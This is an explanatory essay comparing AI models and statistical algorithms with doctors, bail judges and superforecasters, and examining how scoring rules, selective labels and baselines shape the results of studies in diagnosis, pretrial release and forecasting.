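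If a patient's chest pain turned out to be acid reflux, a list of heart attack, lung clot and torn aorta would earn no credit in this experiment. Yet a doctor may have to rule out those diseases first, because missing one could kill the patient. The teaching cases came closer to testing this skill. In 18 of them, graders measured the share of diagnoses a doctor must not miss that appeared in the first list. The model's median share was 92%, not significantly higher than the doctors'.

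According to the 2024 preprint of *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the researchers sampled only patients admitted to the hospital. The experiment therefore could not show how often the model would raise a false alarm about someone doctors had sent home. The two doctors compared with the model were specialists in internal medicine, who look after patients on the wards, not emergency physicians.

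In an interview with Narang (2026) for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, said the study shows that the models' diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data, but not that deploying them would improve care. He compared the model to a second set of eyes. The scores suit that use quite well, since a second reader is there to mention a disease that others may have overlooked.

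### Marks for every item listed

Answering the management cases meant saying what to do next for a patient, which is much closer to making a decision. The doctors' 34% comes from a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*. In the trial, 92 doctors worked through five cases with ordinary resources such as web searches, and half could also use GPT-4. An expert panel had agreed on the marking schemes over several rounds. Access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of such trials.

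Allen Li, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects that these schemes reward long lists. One question, about a patient losing weight without trying, offers 19 points across 22 items. A scan of the abdomen earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford food. No item subtracts points, so ordering a needless test doesn't lower the score. Li notes an exception, a question about antibiotics that gives no points for clinically wrong choices, but they don't lower the score either.

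Li found a similar problem in the published cases, where graders also marked the model's plan for further tests. For one patient with Crohn's disease, the model proposed more than 30 tests and consultations, including visits to four kinds of specialist and, if doctors suspected leukaemia, a bone marrow biopsy. The graders rated the plan "helpful", one step below the top mark.

Suppose that, under such a scheme, the key for a case lists ten useful tests. A doctor names four tests, all on the key. A model names 25, of which nine are on the key and 16 are not.

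| Marking scheme | Doctor | Model |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each test on the key | 4 | 9 |
| The same, minus ¼ point for every other test | 4 | 5 |
| The same, minus ½ point for every other test | 4 | 1 |
| Pass only if the list matches the key exactly | Fail | Fail |

The answers are the same in every row. The model wins if a needless test does less than about a third as much harm as a useful test does good; otherwise, the doctor wins.

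The formula for the action threshold, F / (F + M), explains why. M is the one point lost by leaving out a test that is on the key, and F is the deduction for listing one that is not. With a deduction of ¼, a test is worth listing if it has at least a 20% chance of being on the key. With no deduction, the threshold is zero, and the best answer includes every test with any chance of being useful. Doctors don't treat patients that way, because tests cost money, cause delay and sometimes injure people. A doctor could judge the value of each test as well as the model does and still get less than half its score, only because the doctor leaves out tests that are unlikely to help.

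### What survives of the criticism

Long lists probably don't explain the whole gap. GPT-4 on its own scored only 42% on the management cases, little more than the doctors, so the scheme did not give high marks to every language model. But Li notes that the newer model could write extremely long answers, and neither side has shown how much of its lead came from listing more items and how much from choosing better ones. Re-marking all the answers with a deduction for needless items could show this.

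Li also objects to the use of doctors' scores from earlier studies. Those doctors had the same cases as the new model, although Li writes that they had different ones. The graders did differ, since two doctors marked the new model's management answers, while Goh and colleagues' team had marked the answers from GPT-4 and the earlier doctors. If the new graders were more generous, that explains part of the gap. The new graders could test this by marking a sample of the old answers.

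The doctors and the model may also have had different amounts of time. The doctors' 74% on the six diagnostic cases comes from another trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which 50 doctors had an hour for up to six cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that they spent about nine minutes on each. A doctor who left out a point to get to the next case lost marks for it, whereas the model had no time limit.

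In that trial, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly more than those who could not, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial did not test either explanation. Whatever the cause, GPT-4's score when working alone was a poor guide to how well doctors did with its help.

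Li also argues that the model's advantage in the emergency experiment shrank as more information came in. Its lead over the better doctor did shrink, but only at admission. Its lead over the other doctor grew from 13 patients at triage to 15 after the first assessment, then fell to nine at admission. Li suggests that marking schemes that reward lists help the model most when there is little information to narrow the lists down. But every list was limited to five items, which leaves less room for this effect than in the management cases.

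The gap might close for a simpler reason. According to the preprint, by the time patients were admitted, the record that both sides read included the treating doctors' assessment and plan. A reader could see what other doctors already thought was wrong and put it on the list. The final stage is therefore a weaker test of working out a diagnosis from raw facts, and the near-tie there doesn't prove that doctors catch up when they have better evidence.

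### Asking for probabilities

The probability cases separated prediction from action more clearly than the other five experiments, because they asked how likely a disease was, not what to do about it. The human answers came from an earlier survey of 553 practitioners, most of them doctors. An expert panel set the reference ranges from published research. The preprint gives these median estimates after a positive test result.

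| Suspected disease | Reference range | Model | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 3–9% | 3% | 50% |
| Reduced blood supply to the heart | 2–11% | 11% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |

Caution doesn't easily explain the practitioners' errors. A doctor who fears missing a cancer may reasonably order a biopsy at a low probability, but that fear doesn't justify reporting 50% when the probability is about 6%. This evidence suggests that many doctors are poor at estimating the risk of common diseases. The model was much better than the practitioners on two of the four diseases and just as badly wrong on the other two. Its average error was smaller than theirs in 11 of the 12 estimates that the preprint lists, which include estimates from before and after testing.

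Even an error this large does harm only if it moves the estimate across the threshold for acting. The practitioners were not asked what they would do, so the experiment cannot show how often their misjudgments would have led to the wrong action.

### When one wrong option fails the answer

Two weeks before the *Science* article, another study seemed to find the opposite. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from a medical manual. The models did worst at differential diagnosis, or listing the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms. All 21 failed more than 80% of the questions on this task, but fewer than 40% of those on the final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the research, announced that AI models still fall short in clinical reasoning.

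For each question, models had to select every correct option from a list. They failed if they missed one correct option or included one wrong one. According to a commentary on the medical website Peter Attia MD, the same models were about 75% accurate on differential diagnosis when they could earn partial credit.

Both figures can describe the same performance. If a model judges each of a question's six options correctly 75% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all six right about 18% of the time (0.75⁶) and fails the question the other 82%. The failure rate rises with the number of options, even if the model judges each disease just as accurately.

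The scoring rule therefore produced the alarming failure rate, but it probably does not fully explain why models did worse on differential diagnosis. Even with partial credit, their accuracy was about 21 points lower than on the final diagnosis. Part of this gap is to be expected, because a case contains far more information by the time it asks for a final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues instead attribute the gap to models settling on a single answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open. The failure rate cannot support this explanation, because a model failed whether it listed one disease too many or one too few.

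The study's overall score also makes the models look weaker than their accuracy does. Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy in five domains as the corners of a pentagon, then scored the model by the pentagon's area relative to a perfect one, intending to penalise uneven performance. Because area grows with the square of length, even a perfectly even model with 88% accuracy in every domain would score only 77%. The models' accuracy ranged from 81% to 90% and their overall scores from 64% to 78%, and most of that difference comes from the squaring.

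No doctors took the test, so nobody knows how many would have passed under the same rule. Rao and colleagues state that they did not design it to compare models with clinicians. A doctor seeing a real patient wouldn't usually consider the work a failure just because the list of possible diagnoses included one extra disease.

Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. Models built for step-by-step reasoning had an average overall score of 76%, compared with 67% for the rest. The best group included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, but even these failed most of the questions on differential diagnosis. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, so the models were not at their strongest, and the models' developers have since replaced them. Other studies also show rapid improvement. On 70 of the published cases in the *Science* study, GPT-4's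 diagnosis was exact or very close 73% of the time, compared with 89% for o1-preview.

### Charging for tests

A marking scheme can also penalize needless tests directly. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, did this with 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals only what the diagnostician asks for. If the file lacks a requested test result, that model generates a plausible one, so that a missing result doesn't give away which tests mattered.

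Each visit cost $300 and could include any number of questions. Test prices came from the 2023 price list of one large US health system. Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues for cheaper tests. In the MAI-DxO results below, that model is OpenAI's o3.

| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
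| 21 doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, lower-cost version | 80% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate version | 86% | $7,184 |

The doctors worked on only the 56 most recent cases, but the models did at least as well on those as on the full set. The comparison also counted spending, so it took long lists of tests into account. Counting only correct diagnoses would rank o3 almost level with the cheaper version of MAI-DxO, even though o3 spent more than three times as much. Lower spending cannot explain the doctors' low score, because a system that spent less than they did was right four times as often.

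Nori and colleagues report accuracy and cost separately and don't say how much a correct diagnosis is worth. Moving from the cheaper version of their system to the most accurate one costs about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether that is worth paying depends on the benefit of the diagnosis. A hospital might pay it to find a curable cancer, but not to give a more exact name to a disease it would treat the same way. The researchers acknowledge that price is also only a rough guide to harm, because it leaves out pain, risk and delay.

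The 21 doctors, all generalists and 17 of them in primary care, worked without their usual resources. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The ban was reasonable because the doctors could have found the published cases online and copied the answers, but it also stopped them from looking up unfamiliar diseases, as generalists normally would with cases like these. In their normal work, they could also have asked a colleague or referred the patient to a specialist.

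Nori and colleagues ask whether the system should be compared with a single doctor or a whole hospital team. Their results support the narrower claim that it is far better at naming rare and difficult diseases than a generalist working alone from memory. That advantage may matter most where patients have no specialist to see. The results are weak evidence of how the system would perform in ordinary practice, because none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. The test therefore could not penalize a system for finding something serious in everyone.

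### Recommendations in urgent care

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) compared recommendations for real patients in 461 visits to an online urgent-care clinic run with the Los Angeles hospital Cedars-Sinai. Patients first answered about 25 questions in an automated chat. An AI system then proposed a diagnosis and any prescriptions, tests and referrals, and a doctor saw the patient by video and made the decision.

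Experienced doctors graded both sets of recommendations on a four-step scale. They rated the system's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the doctors' decisions optimal in 67.1%. They judged 2.8% of the system's recommendations potentially harmful, compared with 4.6% of the doctors' decisions. The grades were equal in about two-thirds of visits. In the rest, the system did better nearly twice as often as the doctor.

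Both sides recommended actions, so the study avoids the most basic mismatch. But the doctors had to handle a wider range of patients. When the system was uncertain whether someone needed an emergency department, it suggested considering one and withheld all its other advice. This happened in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, and the researchers left all of them out. The doctors still had to decide what to do for those patients. Burgess's psychiatrists had an advantage similar to the system's when they left difficult prisoners undecided. The researchers had also restricted the study to kinds of symptoms for which the system had already been highly accurate.

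The doctors had information that the system lacked. They spoke to patients, some of whom changed their story after the chat, and could see signs such as a bleeding eye. Graders who preferred the doctor often did so for one of these reasons, or because the system had sent someone to an emergency department unnecessarily. When they preferred the system, the doctor had most often skipped a useful test, departed from a guideline or failed to refer the patient for an examination in person. The doctors could also have read the system's advice before deciding, though they had to scroll down to see it and nobody recorded whether they did. The study therefore did not compare the system with doctors working independently.

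The reference standard probably favoured the system as well. The graders gave their top mark only to care that followed guidelines, and the developers had built rules from guidelines into the system. The graders did allow for context, such as a patient's travel plans when a prescription was a borderline choice, but they knew which recommendations came from the system. K Health, which developed the system, paid for the study, and its employees took part in the grading.

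A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic for a viral infection has departed from the guideline and probably made a poor decision, whatever the patient wanted. Other departures are harder to judge from a transcript. Zeltzer and colleagues did not know what happened to the patients afterwards, so they could not check whether people whose doctors skipped a recommended test came to harm.

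## Records of real decisions by judges and doctors

Written cases leave out what happens after a decision, but court records include some of it. They show which defendants a judge released before trial and whether those people came back to court. Researchers can train a model on old cases, use it to rank other past defendants by predicted risk, and estimate what would have happened if the court had released those with the lowest predicted risk.

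These studies observe professionals doing their real job, but three obstacles can make judges look worse than they are. First, outcomes are known for only some cases. Court records show whether a released defendant came to court, but nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done. This is called the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns from. The Pennsylvania parole study had the same problem.

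Judges also have private information, such as how a defendant behaved in the courtroom, that never reaches the data. This information makes selective labels more harmful. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, give the example of a gang tattoo that predicts crime. If judges never release young defendants who have one, the records of released young people include only those without tattoos. A model trained on these records would underestimate the risk of crime among young defendants.

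The remaining obstacle is omitted payoffs, which are aims the decision-maker had that the model's target leaves out. A model that predicts only missed court dates might prevent more of them than judges do, but it might do so by releasing people whom the judges had jailed for fear of violence.

### Bail in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the law gives judges an unusually narrow aim. Bail judges are not supposed to consider guilt or punishment, and New York's law told them to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers write that it would be foolish to draw similar conclusions about sentencing, where judges also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse, none of which anyone measures. They add that older contests between experts and formulas largely ignored selective labels and, to a lesser degree, omitted payoffs.

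The data cover 758,027 defendants for whom New York City judges made a bail decision between 2008 and 2013. The judges released about 74% of them, and 15% of those released missed a court date. The model used each defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race, to estimate their chance of missing court. The researchers tested it on cases it had not been trained on.

If the court had released the same number of people but chosen them by the model's ranking, missed court dates would have fallen by about 25%. Or the court could have cut the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4% with no increase in missed court dates. The researchers repeated the exercise on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, counting new arrests as well as missed court dates. The gains were smaller but still large, at 19% less misconduct or 24.5% less jailing.

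These simulations require outcomes for people the judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts, which the tattoo example gives reason to doubt. But most of the gain came from jailing high-risk people whom the judges had released, and their behaviour is on record. The researchers also tried an extreme assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient fifth of judges would have missed court if released. The simulations still showed 58% of the original reduction in missed court dates and 44% of the original reduction in jailing.

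A shortage of jail space might have forced judges to release people they considered dangerous. The researchers checked this by requiring the model to match the city's actual release rate in every three-month period, and the results hardly changed. This rules out long shortages as the explanation, but not shortages of a few days.

The simulations also assume that judges would always follow the model. Kleinberg and colleagues present them as an estimate of how much decisions could improve, not as a proposal to let software decide.

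### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Judges released almost half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed court. These releases could reflect good prediction combined with a high threshold for jailing, rather than poor prediction. A judge who considers needless jailing very harmful might knowingly release someone who is more likely than not to miss court.

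Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by comparing several judges, but not from one judge's decisions alone. In New York, which judge hears a case depends mainly on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges in the same courthouse see similar defendants. If the judges all rank defendants correctly by risk and differ only in their thresholds, a strict judge will jail everyone a lenient judge would jail, plus the riskiest of those the lenient judge would release.

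Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. High-risk defendants miss court half the time and low-risk defendants 10% of the time. The lenient judge releases 900 people and the strict judge 800.

| Policy | High-risk released | Low-risk released | Missed court dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 150 | 750 | 150 |
| Strict judge | 110 | 690 | 124 |
| Lenient judge's releases, minus 100 high-risk people | 50 | 750 | 100 |
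| Lenient judge's releases, minus 52 high-risk people | 98 | 750 | 124 |

The strict judge jails 100 more people than the lenient one and prevents 26 more missed court dates. Jailing 100 of the high-risk people whom the lenient judge released would have prevented 50, and jailing just 52 of them would have prevented 26. The lenient judge released everyone involved and the court recorded what they did, so these figures don't require guessing what people in jail would have done.

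The strict judge might have seen something alarming about the 60 additional low-risk people. If so, jailing them would have prevented many missed court dates. If all 60 had been certain to miss court, only 15 of the strict judge's low-risk releases would have missed court, instead of 69.

The New York records show the same pattern. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83% of defendants. The next most lenient fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. A court could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 2.8 points more if it had used the model to choose whom to jail among the people the most lenient judges released. With the full 6.6 points, it could have cut missed court dates by 20%. All of the second group's extra detentions could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did.

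This method would fail if lenient judges were unusually good at using private information, because the people they released would then be safer than their records suggest. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model only on defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, then using it to predict how defendants released by stricter judges would behave. If the lenient judges had been unusually good at using private information, these predictions would have been too optimistic, but they were about right.

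### Other aims a judge may have

Whatever the law says, a judge may care more about violence than about missed court dates. Preventing one hardly conflicts with preventing the other here, because people who are likely to miss court are also more likely to be arrested again. Releasing the same number of defendants, but choosing them by their risk of missing court, would also have reduced new arrests by 11%, and arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13%. Using a model trained to predict those three crimes could have reduced arrests for them by 57%, and still led to fewer missed court dates than the judges' decisions did.

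Judges may also want to avoid jailing too many people from minority groups. Under the model's ranking, 90.1% of the people in jail would have been Black or Hispanic, compared with 88.9% under the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues then stopped the model from jailing more Black or more Hispanic defendants than the judges had. This constraint barely increased missed court dates.

The data did not cover jobs or families, so the researchers could not check directly whether judges were trying to protect them. They offer indirect evidence from a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which judges who received guidelines based on predicted risk changed their decisions. They argue that judges who were already balancing risk against their other aims would not have needed the guidelines.

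That argument is weak because the Philadelphia judges might have followed the guidelines even if their own predictions had been good. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright considers this result consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of certain decisions for judges. For example, a judge who releases someone on official advice may expect less blame if that person commits a crime.

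### Does private information help?

Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether judges gain anything from what they see in the courtroom. They trained another model to predict the judge's decisions instead of the defendant's behavior, using only the recorded facts. If judges make good use of their private information, they should make better decisions than this model.

The real judges did worse than the imitation. Starting again from the most lenient judges' releases, the imitation could have matched the second group's reduction in missed court dates by increasing jailing by 4.7 points instead of 6.6. Averaging the opinions of many judges doesn't fully explain this, because imitations trained on a single judge's cases also did better than the real judges.

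This is close to the evidence Grove and Meehl lacked about why experts depart from a formula. Whatever led New York judges away from their own usual pattern, perhaps a defendant's appearance or the judge's mood that day, made their decisions worse on average.

### Can a hidden aim excuse any choice?

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, develops a statistical test of whether one decision-maker's choices could be consistent with accurate prediction under any payoffs and private information of a given kind. A researcher can use the test without assuming particular payoffs or private information. This answers a possible defense of the judges, that each has different aims and a researcher who does not know these aims cannot call any choice a mistake.

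If the payoffs from jailing or releasing can differ for every type of defendant, a judge may have a separate risk threshold for each type, and nearly any pattern of choices is consistent with accurate predictions. The same is true if nothing is known about whether the jailed defendants would have missed court, since the judge may have known that all of them would. Rambachan proves that a test for prediction mistakes needs a limit on which characteristics can affect the payoffs and an upper limit on how many jailed defendants would have missed court.

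More lenient judges provide the second limit. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants of the same race and age group with similar criminal records. The judge releases 60, and 18 of them miss court. More lenient judges release 90 out of 100 similar defendants, and 27 of those miss court. Even if the other ten would all have missed court too, the total would be 37. The first judge's releases account for 18 of those, so at most 19 of the 40 people that judge jailed would have missed court, or 47.5%.

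Suppose the same judge also releases defendants of the same race and age group who have worse records, and 55% of them miss court. If only race and age can affect the payoffs, the judge must have one threshold for both groups. Everyone released had an estimated risk no higher than the threshold, so the threshold must be at least 55%. Everyone jailed had an estimated risk no lower than the threshold, so it can be at most 47.5%, and no threshold meets both conditions.

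Private information cannot explain the contradiction in this judge's decisions. Courtroom impressions might well justify releasing one person and jailing another with the same record. But accurate estimates must match, on average, what the defendants actually did, and the contradiction depends only on those averages.

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases in its sample, using records from the same years that Kleinberg and colleagues studied.

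| Characteristics allowed to affect the judge's payoffs | Judges who failed |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge was a felony | 32% |

These figures include a correction for testing 25 judges at once, since a few may fail by chance. Without it, about half failed. When the researchers allowed for judges weighing missed court dates, non-violent crimes and violent crimes differently, at least 20% still failed. When the outcome was any missed court date or new arrest, at least 64% failed.

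The shares are lower bounds, because the test detects only mistakes that none of the permitted payoffs could explain. A judge who passes may therefore still predict badly, and one who fails may predict well if the list of permitted characteristics is too short. For example, parents of small children might be more likely to miss court, but jailing them might also do more harm. A judge who released them for the children's sake could fail the test while predicting perfectly, because the records don't include family information. The test shows what other explanations a judge's decisions would need, but readers have to decide whether those explanations are believable.

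For every judge who failed, the largest violation was among the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk or the fifth with the highest. Where the evidence was clear enough to tell, these judges had treated very safe and very risky defendants too much alike. Their decisions about defendants in the middle were consistent with accurate prediction.

Rambachan simulated replacing the judges who made these mistakes with an algorithmic rule, and scored the results by the harm from missed court dates and from detention. Replacing them only at the extremes was never worse than leaving them to decide every case, and improved the most pessimistic estimate of overall welfare by up to 20%. Replacing them in every case could make that estimate up to 25% worse, depending on the relative cost of the two harms. Even a judge who predicts some cases badly may therefore decide others better than the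 algorithm would.

### When judges overrule an algorithm

New York's judges already had a recommendation from a simple six-item checklist, but it predicted poorly and they gave it little weight. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a large mid-Atlantic city where judges received a more detailed report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overruled the algorithm in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

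A judge may overrule an algorithm out of leniency, without disagreeing about who is risky. To separate leniency from disagreement about risk, Angelova and colleagues built on a method that Lakkaraju and others used in 2017, and compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For instance, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule that released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Any difference in misconduct must then come from how the judge and the rule ranked defendants.

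The rule would release some people whom the judge had jailed, so the researchers again had to estimate missing outcomes. For defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released. They then extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100%, to estimate how the whole group would have behaved. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers did not have to extend the line far.

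The rate of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, was on average 2.4 percentage points higher among the people judges released than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as about 40%.

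The judges' other aims don't seem to explain the result. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was 91% when the researchers weighted each offence by its cost to society, and similar when they counted only missed court dates or only new violent offences. Judges who predicted better than the algorithm also tended to produce smaller racial disparities, so the others had not simply given up accuracy for fairness.

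Angelova and colleagues also calculate that releasing everybody would have lowered the misconduct rate per person released from 15.9% to 14.7%. But the judges released only 83% of defendants, so there were about 13 cases of misconduct for every 100 defendants, compared with almost 15 if all 100 had been released. Per 100 defendants, releasing everyone would have meant one or two more cases of misconduct and 17 fewer people in jail. Many people would accept that exchange, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how much weight one gives to each outcome, which the misconduct rate doesn't measure.

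The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This was probably not luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify most of the better ones with confidence, so the researchers compared a group likely to be better with a group likely to be worse. The two groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar experience and political affiliations, although former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

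The better and worse judges seem to have differed in how they used private information. Angelova and colleagues built a model to imitate each group's decisions, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had done. The better judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while the worse judges did worse than theirs. The average result from New York may therefore hide a minority of judges who can recognise the unusual facts that justify departing from a prediction.

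The researchers also asked the judges which factors mattered when they set money bail. The better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while awaiting trial, they jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

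### Doctors and tests for heart attacks

Medical records have the same gaps. Rambachan describes emergency doctors deciding whether to give a patient a stress test, which can help show whether the patient has had a heart attack. The records contain results only for patients doctors chose to test, and those doctors may have noticed symptoms that nobody wrote down.

Over-testing is easier to detect than under-testing. Suppose a model identifies 1,000 tested patients as low-risk, and the tests find a heart problem in five of them. If doctors had tested these patients because of worrying signs missing from the data, the tests should have found more. Whether 199 needless tests are too many for each useful one still depends on how the benefit of finding a heart problem compares with the expense and harm of the needless tests.

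Untested patients have no test result, but their later health can partly substitute for one. Unlike a jailed defendant, who has no chance to miss court, an untested patient goes home and may return with a heart attack. If this happens often to untested patients to whom the model assigned a high risk, doctors have probably tested too few patients in that group. But a doctor may have skipped the test because the patient was too frail for the treatment it could lead to. That patient's death would look like a missed diagnosis, even though the decision was sound.

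Chance differences in testing can help here, as differences between judges do in court. Rambachan writes that Mullainathan and Obermeyer argued in a 2022 study of heart attacks that staffing made doctors more likely to order stress tests on some days of the week than on others. If the patients who arrive on different days are otherwise similar, a researcher can compare their later health. If high-risk patients do better when they arrive on a day with more testing, frailty would not explain it, because frail patients arrive on every day of the week.

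Rambachan notes that researchers who study medical testing generally assume a doctor's payoffs are the same for every patient. His own analysis of judges allowed payoffs to vary with characteristics such as age. The assumption is doubtful when a patient's frailty makes a test less useful, and a researcher who relies on it may treat a doctor's sensible decision not to test that patient as a bad prediction.

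Research on medical guidelines gives reasons both to distrust and to respect doctors' departures from them. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and others of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It found that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of the departures, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But Finkelstein and others found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. Angelova and colleagues suggest that this may be because doctors know things the guidelines leave out.

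### Stand-ins and one-sided feedback

A recorded outcome may be only a stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about. Judges want to prevent crime, but the records show only arrests, which depend on the police as well as the defendant. Some people commit crimes without being caught, and police arrest others who did nothing wrong. A model might predict arrests better than a judge partly because it has learned whom the police tend to arrest. Courts record missed appearances more directly, but a person who forgot the date counts the same as one who fled the state. Rambachan's test does not solve this problem, because the researcher has to choose the outcome before running it.

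Selective labels also make it hard for judges to learn from experience whether an algorithm predicts better than they do. Suppose that in one year a judge jails 60 defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing. Even if 55 of them would have come to court if released, the judge never finds out.

The algorithm recommends jailing the other 40, and the judge releases them. If 16 miss court and 24 appear, the judge may conclude that the algorithm is wrong more often than it is right. But it may have predicted a 40% risk of missing court for each of them, which matches the share who did, and recommended jail because its designers set a lower risk threshold than the judge's. The judge would then have mistaken a difference in payoffs for a bad prediction.

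Judges with more experience have received more of this one-sided feedback. That may be one reason Angelova and colleagues found no clear relationship between a judge's experience and how well the judge did against the algorithm.

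## Forecasting contests and official forecasts

In a forecasting contest, nearly every question gets an answer, whereas a judge never finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. An election takes place whatever the entrants predicted, and the organisers can then score every probability. People and models also have the same job in these contests, which is to estimate how likely something is. Official forecasts are harder to interpret because the people who write them know how they will be used. Hurricane forecasters, for example, know that coastal towns use their forecasts to help decide on evacuations.

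### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing contest between AI systems and people. According to *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced it, the contest uses only questions that are unresolved when entrants submit their forecasts, so no model can have learned the answers in training. Some are dataset questions, which software generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest are market questions, which come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and often concern one-off events.

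The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, who took part in 2024. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that each person answered 20 questions drawn at random from 200, and the organisers combined the answers.

Entrants give probabilities, which the contest grades with Brier scores. But the superforecasters and the latest models answered no questions in common, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, so the scores need an adjustment for difficulty. Suppose superforecasters scored 0.08 on the 2024 questions and a new model scores 0.10 on a later set. If an older model scored 0.12 on the first set and 0.15 on the second, the later questions seem harder by 0.03. Subtracting this gives the new model 0.07, which is better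 than the superforecasters' 0.08. The adjustment assumes that superforecasters would have found the later questions harder by the same amount, and nobody can check this without having them answer those questions.

The superforecasters had a clear lead in late 2025, scoring 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower scores are better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026 the gap had almost gone. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from Cassi AI as the best entrant. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of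 the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results don't show a difference in accuracy, but one could still exist.

AI systems did best on the dataset questions. On a preliminary ranking that counts only these, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters. If the ranking holds up, the superforecasters simply predicted less well than those entries, since both sides gave probabilities under a proper scoring rule and neither had to act on the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that dataset questions suit language models because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data and working out how often similar things have happened. On market questions, which need more judgment about unusual events, Cassi's system became the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

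Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are racing against "a frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. The institute lists the same caveat and has announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. The 2024 group may also be out of date because a superforecaster working today could consult the models.

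A reader of one of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier reports complained that the benchmark was unfair to the model instead, because it compared a single model with the median of a crowd. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than most of its members. This matters less for Cassi's system, which is itself a kind of crowd. But for a company choosing between one forecaster and one model, the comparison with a crowd understates how well the model would do against the forecaster.

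### Bots against professionals

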